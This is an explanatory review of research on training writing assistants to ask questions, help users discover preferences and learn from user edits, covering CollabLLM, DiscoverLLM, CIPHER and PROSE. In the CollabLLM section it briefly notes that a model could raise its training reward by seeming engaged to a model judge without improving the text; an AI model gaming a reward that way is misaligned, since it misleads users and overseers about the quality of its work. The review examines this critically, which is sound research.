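REVOIR simulates possible exchanges before each reply, while the user waits. CollabLLM does this only during training, so the finished model can reply without it. At each point in a practice conversation, the model writes several possible replies. For each one, the model and a simulated user continue the conversation for up to two more turns. They do this three times, because the continuations can differ. The method then scores the three conversations and credits the reply with the average, which Wu and colleagues call the multiturn-aware reward:

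MR(reply) = average of R(conversation so far + reply + continuation)

R = S(final result, target) − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J

S measures success at the task, such as whether code passes its tests. For documents, it is BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 (often multiplied by 100) for how many short sequences of words a text shares with a target text. The second term penalises long conversations by counting the tokens (words and word fragments) that the user reads or writes. For documents, λ is 0.0001, so every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.1, up to a maximum penalty of 1. J is a model judge's score from 0 to 1 for how engaging the conversation was.

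In one example, a user needed to write about how optimism can improve well-being. A conventionally trained model returned a full article, which the user found too formal, and many more exchanges followed. The CollabLLM model first asked which of three tones the user wanted and whether to highlight resilience or relationships. After the user answered, it proposed a short opening paragraph and suggested adding an anecdote.

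Wu and colleagues report a BLEU score of 0.46 for the conversation that began with questions and 0.32 for the other, with judge's scores of 0.8 and 0.2. They give 1,390 tokens for both, although they call only one conversation efficient, so one count may be a misprint. Taking the figures as they stand,

R(asking first) = 0.46 − 0.139 + 0.8 = 1.121

R(drafting first) = 0.32 − 0.139 + 0.2 = 0.381

If two other continuations of the first conversation scored 0.95 and 0.93, the opening questions would earn a reward of about 1.00.

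The judge's score accounts for 0.60 of the 0.74 difference between these conversations. A model could therefore raise its reward substantially by seeming engaged, even if the article hardly improved. The judge may have had less influence in practice, since rewards in the training data for documents averaged only 0.31 for the replies the method preferred and 0.25 for those it rejected.

### Results for documents

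The researchers applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They first generated conversations with GPT-4o as the assistant and GPT-4o-mini as the user. They trained Llama on these offline, either by having it imitate the highest-scoring replies (supervised fine-tuning) or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. In the online versions, Llama then held its own conversations with the simulated user and learned from the rewards, through either DPO again or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a model in small steps towards higher rewards.

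For the writing test, the researchers took 100 articles from the blogging site Medium. A simulated user asked for help writing each one, and the researchers used BLEU to compare the final document with the original.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | BLEU (0–100) | Tokens per conversation | Judged interactivity (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.2 | 2,490 | 46 |
| Base model, prompted to be proactive | 35.0 | 2,180 | 62 |
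| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 2,210 | 68 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 2,150 | 82 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 2,000 | 92 |
| Online PPO | 38.5 | 2,000 | 78 |

A prompt that told the base model to ask questions and offer guidance raised BLEU by 2.8 points, and online training added another 1.8 to 3.5. The paper's headline figure of 18.5% better task performance is the average gain over the prompted model on three tasks: 5% for documents, 18% for code and 32% for mathematics, where the share of correct answers rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

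Interactivity scores rose partly because of how interactivity is defined. The judge's instructions limit the top score to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so a model that learns to ask more questions will tend to score higher. The training reward included a similar judgement.

It is also unclear how much looking ahead improved the documents. Wu and colleagues compared three rewards based only on the immediate reply with three based on looking one, two or three turns ahead. BLEU was between 36.5 and 37.3 for all six, while judged interactivity varied more, from 54 to 70. The BLEU scores may be similar because the practice conversations contained GPT-4o's replies, and a small model can improve by copying a stronger one whichever reward is used to select the examples.

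CollabLLM gives better evidence that the training affected when the model asked questions. The researchers took a version trained only on coding and asked it both clear and ambiguous questions about short stories. In one story, a child visits a zoo with his grandparents, and "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or leaving the child. The model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, up from 16% and 10% for the base model. It had become better at telling them apart, but it also asked for clarification more often when none was needed.

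### A target the simulated author can read

In the document test, the simulated user can read the whole target article. Its instructions are to treat the article as what the user would consider satisfactory, start with vague requests and avoid copying the text. The simulated user's goal is therefore fixed from the start, as in VagueBench, although Wu and colleagues intended the simulation to resemble users whose needs may evolve. In experiments with DiscoverLLM, CollabLLM performed worse when the user's intent was still unformed.

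BLEU is a poor measure even of a fixed intent. Suppose the target is an 850-word version of the restaurant essay that stops as the narrator hands back her apron. A draft that repeats it word for word and then adds a 50-word paragraph on resilience would score about 94 out of 100, although it has the ending the author rejected. A draft that describes the same summer and stops at the same moment, but in different sentences, could score far lower. A draft also doesn't score higher because the author would like it better than the target.

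### The study with 201 online workers

The researchers also tested CollabLLM with 201 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They assigned each person a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. The participants chose a topic from a list, made notes, and wrote the piece with one of three anonymous assistants: the base model, the base model with the proactive prompt, or CollabLLM. They rated the conversation after every three exchanges, then rated the document and the whole interaction from 1 to 10.

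Among people who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the base model. The paper's claim of a 17.6% increase in satisfaction matches this difference, which is in percentage points. The average ratings were closer. Microsoft's article about the project, *CollabLLM*, reports that the model scored 0.12 points higher than the better of the two alternatives for document quality and 0.14 points higher for interaction. If the groups were equal, about 67 people used each assistant, too few to establish differences of that size.

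Workers spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the base model and 15.6% less than with the prompted version, which often asked unnecessary questions. One worker complained that the prompted model repeated the same questions "over and over". CollabLLM sometimes did this too, and some users found its writing bland or had to work to make it more personal.

The study's design probably favoured an assistant that asks questions. Before starting, workers had to answer at least six questions about their piece in more than eight words each. Someone writing a detective story, for example, might already have decided who the detective was and how readers should feel at the end. The assistant could not see these answers, and the researchers told workers not to paste them all in at once, so many details were unstated when the conversation began. Workers also had to complete at least eight exchanges,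 even if they were happy with the first draft.

Some questions may also have helped people with details they had not yet decided. One worker praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". The ratings cannot show how often this happened, because the study did not record what people had decided before the model asked.

### When the simulated user is too cooperative

Later research has concentrated on the simulated user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, varying only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person, as in CollabLLM. Another was fine-tuned on real people's messages from WildChat, and it was vaguer and more likely to withhold information.

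The researchers then followed CollabLLM's study protocol with 283 people, but had them choose between two assistants' replies, shown side by side, at each turn. The assistant trained on conversations with the role-playing model won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The one trained on conversations with the fine-tuned model won 58.1%. On a separate benchmark of real requests, the difference between the two trained assistants was largest for creative writing. Using a larger role-playing model did not significantly improve the results.

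This weakens the case for CollabLLM's simulated user, but it does not show that the original method fails, because Suh and colleagues used a smaller assistant, different models to play the user, and a reward based only on judges' scores for the whole conversation. Their more realistic simulated user also had a fixed intent, summarised from a real conversation.

In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reran only the offline DPO version of CollabLLM. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, it scored 33.1 BLEU on the document task, compared with the base model's 32.2, a difference smaller than the base model's variation between runs. They then trained Gemma online with BLEU as the only reward. Training with a role-playing simulated user lowered its score to 26.1 and lengthened conversations from about 2,470 tokens to 4,000. Training with a fine-tuned simulated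 user raised the score to 34.6.

The researchers blame models that play the user but accept wrong answers or give away the right one. For example, a simulated author might praise a bad edit that a real author would reject, and the assistant would learn to make more edits like it. However, the improved simulated user in this experiment was trained on conversations in which a larger language model played the user, not a person.

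Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far such errors can distort training. If the simulated user's behaviour differs from a real person's by δ at every turn, the gap between the total reward in simulation and in reality is at most

(largest reward per turn) × δ × H(H + 1) / 2

where H is the number of turns. The last factor is 15 for five turns and 55 for ten, so doubling the length of a conversation nearly quadruples the possible error. The actual error may be much smaller, but the result is a reason for caution about long writing sessions.

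Newer methods try to get more information from each simulated conversation. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the final result to estimate how much each turn contributed, and reports better training on document writing and two other tasks. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward from the simulated user instead of a separate judge, which worked somewhat better and required less computation. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulated user that also produces private thoughts and reactions, then turns these into coaching notes on the assistant's replies.

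Training models to serve users who reveal little remains difficult. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tested several training schedules for such users, and none served them better than training with more forthcoming users.

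## Helping authors who do not yet know what they want: DiscoverLLM

CollabLLM's simulated user could read the article it was supposed to want, so it could always answer a good question. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is about users who don't yet know what they want. In its example, a user asks for "a personal essay about a hard lesson", receives one in a neutral, formal tone, and dislikes it without knowing why. The user suggests a "unique tone", but isn't sure what kind when the model asks. The next draft is so emotional that it feels like "too much", and a toned-down version feels "too distant". The user realises only several turns later that the essay should be personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

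Kim and colleagues call this intent discovery and distinguish it from intent elicitation. Elicitation gets a person to state something they have already decided, as when a model asks the essay's author whether she has a particular event in mind. Discovery helps a person form a preference by giving them possibilities to react to. Here, the two drafts could help the user form a preference in a way that asking "What tone do you want?" could not, even though the user disliked both drafts, because the right tone lay somewhere between them.

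### A simulated user with undiscovered requirements

To train a model to help people discover what they want, the researchers had to know when a person had discovered it, and ordinary conversations don't record this. So they built a simulated user whose requirements form trees, with vague ones at the top and more specific ones below. They started with finished works: stories from a Reddit forum, news articles, and drawings in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the distinctive features of each work, made the list vaguer in stages, and arranged the results into trees. Each work produced an average of five or six trees, for aspects such as subject and tone, with about 27 requirements in total.

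The simulated user starts with a few of the vaguest requirements and can ask only for what it has discovered. Suppose it wants a poem that "includes an animal". Below this in the tree is "includes a pet", and below that is "includes a cat". A conversation might go like this:

1. The model writes a poem about a dog. A dog is a pet, so the user discovers that it wants a pet. It can't yet say "cat", so it asks for another type of pet.
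2. The model asks, "What type of pet?" The user makes no progress, because the question does not mention cats.
3. The model asks whether the user would prefer a cat, a rabbit or a parrot. The user discovers that it wants a cat and can now say so.

The user discovers a requirement when a draft satisfies it or when a question or suggestion names it specifically. The user can't discover a requirement before the one above it, but a single reply can reveal requirements at several levels. If the model had begun with a poem about a cat, the user would have discovered "pet" and "cat" together.

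Near misses also help, since people can narrow down what they want by seeing what they don't want. Each requirement has a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each related but wrong option lowers it by 0.25. If the threshold for "cat" is 0.6, the dog lowers it to 0.35. A reply offering a rabbit and a parrot, but no cat, would lower it by another 0.5, taking it below zero. The requirement would then move from "undiscovered" to "emerging", and the user could hint at it but not state it. Further near misses could make it fully discovered.

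This design includes some of the ambiguity that Zhou and colleagues found missing from other simulated users. But the trees contain errors. Kim and colleagues had 38 people check 314 pairs of neighbouring requirements. The two requirements concerned the same aspect of the work in 85.7% of pairs, and in 85.1% of those the lower one was meaningfully more specific, so only about 73% of pairs passed both checks. The researchers argue that these errors affect every model they tested equally.

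### The reward for a reply

CollabLLM simulates the rest of a conversation to score a reply. DiscoverLLM scores each reply immediately:

reward = number of newly discovered requirements − min(0.001 × max(0, tokens − 250), 1)

DiscoverLLM does not penalize the first 250 tokens of a reply, and its penalty for length never exceeds 1. A 900-word essay is roughly 1,200 tokens, so it would lose 0.95 points and would have to help the author discover a requirement just to offset that loss. Two sample endings of 90 words each would fit within the first 250 tokens. If one of them led the author to discover that she wants no moral at the end, the reply would score a full point.

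Wrong options are penalized only for their length. When a reply contains several alternatives, the simulator looks for the best match, and four near misses in one reply are enough to move any requirement up a stage. This encourages a model to offer many short options, although a real author would have to read and compare them all.

The reward also doesn't directly credit the model for meeting a requirement the user has already stated. The model still has some reason to meet it, because if the user has asked for a poem with a cat, a poem without one can't help them discover that they want a tabby.

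To produce training data, the researchers had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 each write a reply at every turn, and continued the conversation with the higher-scoring one. They instructed only GPT-4.1 to explore possibilities when the user's intent was unclear and to build on that intent when it was clear. In creative writing, GPT-4.1's reply scored higher in 73% of turns.

DiscoverLLM then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Some versions were trained to imitate the winning replies (SFT), some to favour each winning reply over the losing one (DPO), and some to do both in succession. One version of Qwen was also trained in conversation with the simulated user, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several replies to the same message and reinforces the better ones.

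### Gains on five of six comparisons

The researchers tested the models on 100 new works for each task, in five-turn conversations. The discovery score is the percentage of requirements the user had discovered by the end, excluding those that every model or no model uncovered. An emerging requirement counts as half. The baselines were the untrained model, the same model with a prompt telling it to be proactive, and, for Llama, CollabLLM.

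| Task | Llama, best baseline | Llama, best DiscoverLLM version | Qwen, best baseline | Qwen, best DiscoverLLM version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Technical writing | 49.0 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| SVG drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

Training raised the score by 2 to 7 points except for Llama in technical writing, where the trained version started behind the untrained one and only caught up by the fifth turn. The table makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it shows the best of three or four versions in each case, and the best training recipe varied. Imitation alone worked best for Qwen in drawing, but it left Qwen marginally worse than the untrained model at creative writing.

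Helping users discover a requirement is also different from meeting it. The researchers asked each model for a final version and had GPT-5.1 check it against the most specific requirements. In creative writing, the Llama version with the highest discovery score helped its simulated users find out the most about what they wanted, but its stories scored 28.4 on this test, below the best baseline's 30.0. No version of either model scored above 39 on any task.

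The prompted baseline was weaker than it needed to be. The researchers instructed the model to always ask for clarification when a message was unclear, and suggested the wording "Could you provide more details so I can assist you better?" Llama mostly did this, asking questions the simulated user couldn't answer, which lowered its drawing score from 45.6 to 40.0. Qwen offered concrete options under the same prompt and improved in creative writing. CollabLLM, which had mainly learned to ask questions in training, fell below the best baseline on all three tasks. A fairer comparison would have used the more detailed instructions that the researchers gave GPT-4.1. They also left GPT-4.1 out of the baselines, so the results don't show whether a stronger model needs this training.

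The trained Llama's average score was still 6–9% higher than the best baseline's when GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user instead of Gemini 3 Flash. On kinds of work not included in training, such as travel plans and website components, the best version scored 54.6 against 48.8.

DiscoverLLM also did well on CollabLLM's document test, in which the user has a fixed target. Over 50 articles, it scored 0.274 BLEU, compared with 0.239 for untrained Llama and 0.214 for CollabLLM. Learning to help users with details they haven't decided on apparently did not make the model worse at finding details they have decided on but not stated.

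However, all these simulated users were language models following instructions. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with such simulated users did much worse when paired with a simulator fine-tuned on real people's messages. DiscoverLLM has not been tested with a simulator of that kind.

### When to explore and when to refine

Kim and colleagues also examined how the Qwen versions behaved from turn to turn in creative writing. They used GPT-5-Nano to label a turn as exploring if the Qwen model mainly offered several options or asked several questions, and as refining if it worked on a single draft. They then looked at every sequence of three turns.

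Untrained Qwen refined its output on all three turns in 91% of sequences. In one conversation, the simulated user wanted a story about a corporate fugitive who is actually the CEO, and was vaguely unhappy with the setting and the technology. The untrained model kept revising minor details, while the DiscoverLLM model offered three different directions. These helped the user discover that it wanted a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology, and the model included both in its next draft.

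The version trained only by imitation had the opposite problem, exploring on all three turns in 43% of sequences, even though users sometimes needed a developed draft before they could discover anything more specific about what they wanted. The version with all three kinds of training had the most even mix of exploring and refining, and the highest discovery score.

| Version of Qwen3-8B (creative writing) | Discovery | Requirements met in the final story | Judged interactivity | Tokens per conversation |
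|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.2 | 30.4 | 36 | 3,410 |
| Prompted | 39.0 | 30.8 | 63 | 3,010 |
| SFT | 34.9 | 31.0 | 90 | 1,590 |
| SFT + DPO | 44.0 | 33.4 | 72 | 2,870 |
| SFT + DPO + GRPO | 45.2 | 33.7 | 83 | 2,050 |

The interactivity column is a reason to be cautious about model judges. The judge gave its highest score to the version that explored too much, although users discovered slightly less about what they wanted with it than with the untrained model. CollabLLM's reward included a similar judgement. A model trained to maximize this judge's score might keep offering the essay's author new endings after she has picked one and is waiting to read it.

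### The study with 75 people

The researchers then asked 75 people from Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants, to write a story, a poem or a personal essay. Each worked with untrained Qwen, prompted Qwen or the SFT + DPO version for at least eight turns. Kim and colleagues left out the preparatory questions from CollabLLM's study so that people could begin without a plan. This makes their study a better test of how well a model helps people with details they have not yet decided.

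Among people who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction 7 or higher out of 10, compared with 78% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. With about 25 people per group, that is a lead of one or two people over the untrained model and three over the prompted one. If users of two assistants were equally likely to give a high rating, at about these rates, a gap of at least three people in either direction would appear by chance about 40% of the time.

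DiscoverLLM's ratings were already higher after the third turn, while the other two models needed more turns to improve. This is consistent with early options helping people find a direction, but the study measured satisfaction and time, not whether people's wishes had become more specific.

The comments are more informative than the percentages. People said the untrained model carried out commands well but repeated itself and made only minor changes. The prompted model helped some people come up with their own ideas, while others felt it "wasted time" before starting. Some people said DiscoverLLM had anticipated what they were thinking. Others found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised", and one complained that it deleted an idea they had asked it to adjust.

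These complaints fit the way the reward works, since it doesn't count the effort of comparing short options or give credit for preserving what the user already likes. The sameness of the options has a different cause. Kim and colleagues say language models' outputs lack variety, so even a model that explores at the right moment may offer an author three versions of much the same ending.

### Questions, examples and explanations

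Other experiments give better evidence that people recognise preferences they could not have stated. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) had a model write 30 replies to the same prompt, identified the main ways their style varied, and turned these into labelled sliders. Sixteen people used the sliders to revise short texts. All of them said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt.

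One person who wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable found a slider labelled "Dissonance" and said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it". People found that the sliders took less effort than writing prompts, but they did not rate the resulting text as reliably closer to what they had in mind.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) examined what kind of help people need. The study asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were imagining buying, such as its price, neckline and material. For each feature, people could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions unaided. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

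The researchers counted any written preference as a success and did not check whether people would stick to it. The buttons may also have encouraged some people to ask for help they didn't need. Even so, the study suggests that the form of help matters, whereas in DiscoverLLM's simulator a question that names the right option always works as well as a draft that contains it. If a model asks a real author, "Should it stop as you hand back your apron?", she may need to read that ending before she knows. If it asks whether she wants free indirect style, in which the narration takes on a character's way of thinking, she may need an explanation first.

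Saracay and colleagues built these differences into a shopping benchmark and found that current training doesn't prepare models for them. GPT-5.2 helped simulated shoppers find the right item 57.0% of the time when questions could uncover every preference, but only 27.7% when some preferences required an example or an explanation. The five models they tested typically asked six to ten questions per conversation and never gave an explanation.

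### Intent that only grows

DiscoverLLM's simulated user can add requirements or make them more specific, but it can't drop one. Saracay and colleagues make the same simplification and acknowledge that real people may revise a preference they had settled on.

Kim and colleagues checked this assumption against their 75 conversations with people and found a reversal in only four. One person moved from fantasy to something "grounded in reality", and another asked for free verse and later wanted the poem to rhyme. They did not count it as a reversal when someone tried one of the model's suggestions and then switched to another.

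The figure is probably an underestimate. A language model first flagged possible reversals and the researchers checked only those, so they would have missed any the model didn't flag. The participants also had little time to change their minds. They chose a topic from a list, wrote for about 15 minutes on average, and received £3. The essay's author, by contrast, has a personal stake in the subject and may return to the draft over several weeks. When she realises that the essay is about her uncle's shame, she has to drop the requirement that the lesson be her own. The simulated user can't drop a requirement, so it gives a model no practice in noticing that an earlier one no longer applies.

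The simulator also treats discovery as uncovering a preference that was there all along. Its trees come from a finished work, and the simulated user can recognise only what that work contains. If the hidden work has a cat, even an excellent poem about a dog can't persuade the user to want a dog. Kim and colleagues accept that real people may form preferences entirely through the interaction, which would give the model more influence over what they come to want. Their reward can't penalise a model for misusing that influence, because the model can't change what the simulated user wants.

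## Learning from an author's edits: PRELUDE and its successors

When an author dislikes a sentence in a draft, she can replace it with a better one without explaining why. A model can then compare the two versions to identify what she rejected and what she preferred. She would have made the edit anyway, so it takes her no extra work, unlike answering a question.

People's choices may also be a better guide to what they want than their own account of it. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, had 50 people compare pairs of imagined situations and choose where they would want help with drafting. People ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had almost no effect on their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the writing would take.

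### How CIPHER turns edits into preferences

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a framework called PRELUDE, in which a model infers a user's preferences from edits and tries to reduce the total amount of editing over time. Their algorithm, CIPHER, does the following for each new task:

1. It finds the most similar earlier tasks (one or five, depending on the version) and retrieves the preference stored with each.
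2. If it has retrieved several preferences, a language model condenses them into a short description of the most common ones.
3. The model writes a draft to fit that description, and the user edits it.
4. If the edit is small, CIPHER assumes the description was right and stores it with the new task. Otherwise, it asks the language model what preference would explain the changes and stores the answer.

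The language model stays the same, so CIPHER needs no separate training for each user. The user could also read and correct the stored descriptions.

CIPHER measures an edit by its Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Gao and colleagues count tokens, but words are easier to follow. Suppose the draft of the restaurant essay says "I was subsequently informed that my employment had been terminated", and the author changes this to "Then I was fired". The distance is 9, because she has inserted one word, replaced one and deleted seven. She may have wanted a shorter sentence, plainer words or a less formal tone, and these three explanations could lead to quite different drafts of the next scene.

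A little later, she changes "He couldn't look at me" to "He could not look at me". The sentence is now longer and slightly more formal, so only one of the three explanations, the preference for plain words, fits both edits. The edit distance is only 2, but the model can learn more from this edit than from the first. If CIPHER's threshold for a small edit were 2 or higher, it would ignore the change and store the preference it already had.

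CIPHER also steers the model toward conventional explanations, with instructions to use a short phrase and "only recommend those preferences that are widely used". Gao and colleagues found that its most common failure on summaries was an incomplete explanation. For example, the model often missed that the user wanted a brief text or one written in the second person.

### Results for summaries and emails

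GPT-4 played both the writing assistant and the user in the main experiments. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each kind of source, such as brief bullet points for encyclopedia articles and, for news, a playful story for young children. The researchers did not tell the assistant which kind of source it had. Each experiment lasted 200 rounds, with five kinds of source for summaries and four for emails. The simulated user first checked whether a draft matched its preference and edited only those that didn't, because without this step GPT-4 rewrote even good drafts.

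| Method | Tokens edited per summary | Tokens edited per email |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| One preference learned from the first five edits | 326 | 123 |
| Five similar drafts and their edits shown as examples | 193 | 162 |
| CIPHER, using five similar tasks | 165 | 50 |
| Told the true preference | 33 | 9 |

CIPHER reduced editing by almost a third for summaries and by 68% for emails. With a different program for matching similar tasks, the reduction for emails was 73%. When the model learned only a single preference, its summaries were worse than when it learned none, probably because it applied one style to every kind of source.

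The improvement in emails is harder to explain. With four kinds of email, random retrieval would find the right kind 25% of the time. This version of CIPHER found it about 25% of the time, compared with 76% for summaries, so the improvement can't have come from identifying which kind of email it was writing. The hidden preferences may have overlapped enough for a description learned from one kind of email to help with another.

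The researchers also asked three people to edit summaries to fit an assigned preference. The three left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from a model that was given the preference. Because the preference was again assigned, the test does not show whether CIPHER can learn what someone actually likes.

### Learning from writing samples

In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue that edit distance is a poor measure of whether a model has understood someone. In their example, two haiku about hot dogs both follow the instruction to write a haiku but are 17 edits apart, while one of them is only 16 edits from an ordinary one-sentence summary. They also object that if a user edits only unsatisfactory drafts, the model can't tell a good draft from an excellent one.

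A more basic problem is that the model's draft affects the edit. In another of their examples, a model wrongly wrote a summary as a series of questions and answers. The simulated user wanted a style for young children, so it simplified the language but kept the questions. A model learning from that edit could conclude that the user liked the format, when the user had only left the model's mistake in place.

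Their benchmark, PLUME, avoids this by having the user write each text from scratch. Their method, PROSE, compares the user's text with its own attempt, revises its description of the user's preferences and tries again, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis". A language model scores how well each of the user's earlier texts supports each part, from −2 to 2, and PROSE drops any part whose average score is too low.

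The table gives average results for four language models, each learning from five texts per user. A score of 0 corresponds to a model with no information about the user's preferences, and 100 to one with complete information.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| CIPHER, adapted to use writing samples | 40 |
| A single inference like CIPHER's, with PROSE's prompts | 61 |
| PROSE | 73 |
| Earlier texts shown as examples | 84 |
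| PROSE and examples together | 88 |

PROSE scored 33 points higher than CIPHER, but about 21 of those points came from better-worded prompts and less than 2 from the consistency check. Showing the model the user's earlier texts worked better on average than describing the user's preferences, although PROSE was slightly ahead with GPT-4o, the strongest model tested. PROSE's descriptions also take up about a tenth as much of the prompt as the earlier texts do, and a person can read and change them. In a test with 16 people, texts written using both descriptions and examples beat those written using examples alone in 69% of comparisons.

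GPT-4o simulated the users and judged the results. The users' preferences were deliberately conspicuous, such as ampersands in place of "and" or the style of an old radio broadcast. A preference for essays that stop before stating their lesson would be harder to detect from five samples. PROSE also loses the main advantage of learning from edits, because the author has to write whole texts herself unless she already has suitable ones.

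### What people leave unedited

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tried simplified versions of these methods on people, and the benefits largely disappeared. With GPT-4o as the user, a single edited summary was enough for both learning methods to beat a model that learned nothing. They also analysed results from 30 people who each revised ten summaries for children or busy managers. Showing the model past edits brought no significant improvement. Keeping a list of inferred preferences brought a significant one, but all eight people in that group seemed to have only cut sentences, and the researchers do not trust the result.

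People also edited differently from GPT-4o. Their summaries for children averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for the simulated users. In one case, the model generated a correct note that a person had shortened the text significantly, but the note didn't include a length, so later summaries were no shorter. The study was small and omitted CIPHER's search for similar tasks, so it doesn't test CIPHER directly. It is still a reason to doubt that the savings measured with simulated users would carry over to real ones.

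People may also stop editing before a text matches what they want. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. Editing moved the style closer to how they wrote unaided, but the finished texts still resembled the model's writing more than their own. Even so, the participants felt that the edited texts represented their style as well as the texts they had written alone did. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) also found, in experiments on opinion writing, that edits were much rarer and smaller than the researchers had expected. When an author leaves a sentence unchanged, that is therefore only weak evidence that she likes it.

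In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), who include members of the PRELUDE group, make some allowance for this. They point out that a model can imitate the edited text, learn to prefer it to the original, or use the amount of editing as a measure of how much work the draft caused. If the author only partly fixes a draft, a model that imitates the result learns the remaining faults, but her preference for that version over the original is still valid evidence. The researchers trained models in these ways, then used the amount of later editing to choose among them. This worked better than relying on one kind of evidence, though the users were again simulated.

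### Acceptance and later editing

*MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies a tool that proposes the next piece of text as someone writes, and models separately whether the writer accepts a suggestion and how they then edit it. To be accepted in this model, a suggestion must first be usable as a continuation and then suit the style and meaning. The paper weights each edit to accepted text by the mental effort it probably took, so correcting a fact counts for more than a superficial change. In recorded writing sessions, this measure had a correlation of 0.69 with editing time, compared with 0.59 for Levenshtein distance.

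The acceptance model is less convincing. It matched experts' decisions on 69–82% of suggestions, depending on the language model used, but its agreement beyond chance was only 0.15–0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Much of the raw agreement could come from one decision being far more common than the other.

Measuring acceptance and editing effort separately showed that one can improve without the other. In simulations based on 60 articles, giving the models a history of the writer's earlier decisions raised the estimated acceptance rate for all four models, but it reduced later editing effort for two and increased it for the other two. In a study with 30 people, a version that also adapted when and how it made suggestions raised acceptance from 22% to 28%, while editing time stayed at about 31 minutes.

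Suppose the essay's author accepts a suggested sentence about her uncle and then rewrites most of it. Her acceptance suggests that the subject was right, even though her edits suggest that the wording was wrong, but PRELUDE's total would record only a large edit.

### Lasting preferences and passing ones

Suppose the author deletes the closing paragraph on resilience. She may dislike stated morals in general, and the model should remember that for her next essay. She may have realised while reading that the essay is about her uncle, so the paragraph no longer fits. Or the scene before it may already have made the point. The edit looks the same in all three cases, but CIPHER prompts its language model to infer only her "generic preference" in style and formatting.

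Some edits supply facts instead of expressing a preference. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 medical consultations in which clinicians edited AI-drafted notes. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support, such as a test result the model had never seen. In a separate experiment with simulated edits to hospital summaries, training on all the edits made models add more unsupported material. Removing unsupported changes and personal style preferences before training largely avoided this problem and kept much of the improvement from training. Similarly, if the author adds the restaurant to a draft, a model trained on her edit might learn to invent workplaces.

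*DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that helps people plan events and write the emails, has a simpler safeguard for the emails. It learns from edits to a plan's content, such as removing people from the contact list, but only from edits to an email's format and style. In both cases, it records the circumstances, such as a first message to someone about available dates. The rule for emails would keep a model from learning to invent a restaurant, but the model might also ignore the deleted moral.

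Repetition is the most obvious sign of a lasting preference. *Promptile* (2026) describes a system that gives priority to a revised preference after the user has rewritten it several times, and lowers the priority of one that the user often rejects in similar situations. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) compares a recent average with a long-run trend. For illustration, score an essay 1 if the author cuts the moral and 0 if she keeps it. Let the recent average cover three essays, and update the trend each time with

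new trend = 0.9 × old trend + 0.1 × latest score

After a long run of cuts, the recent average and the trend are both about 1. If she then keeps one moral, the recent average falls to 0.67 and the trend to 0.90, a gap of 0.23. If she keeps three in a row, the recent average falls to 0 and the trend to 0.73, a gap of 0.73. A system that reacted only to gaps above 0.5 would ignore the single exception, but it would need three more essays to detect the lasting change. It could not detect a change of mind that happens once, in the middle of a single essay.

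An author's words can settle more quickly whether a change should last. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that treats "from now on, be more detailed" as a change to a stored rule, while a temporary exception affects only the current conversation. An edit alone doesn't show which of these the author wants, so after she deletes the moral, the model could ask, "Should I leave these out in future, or just here?" She has just made the decision, so she may well know the answer, and she can give it in one word.

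### Preferences that have gone out of date

CIPHER keeps every stored preference and chooses among them by how similar their tasks are to the current one, regardless of age. If it retrieves five cases and follows the most common preference, an author who changes her mind may have to make the same new edit three times before the new preference outnumbers the old one. The version that retrieves a single case could return to the old preference whenever the current task most resembles one from before the change.

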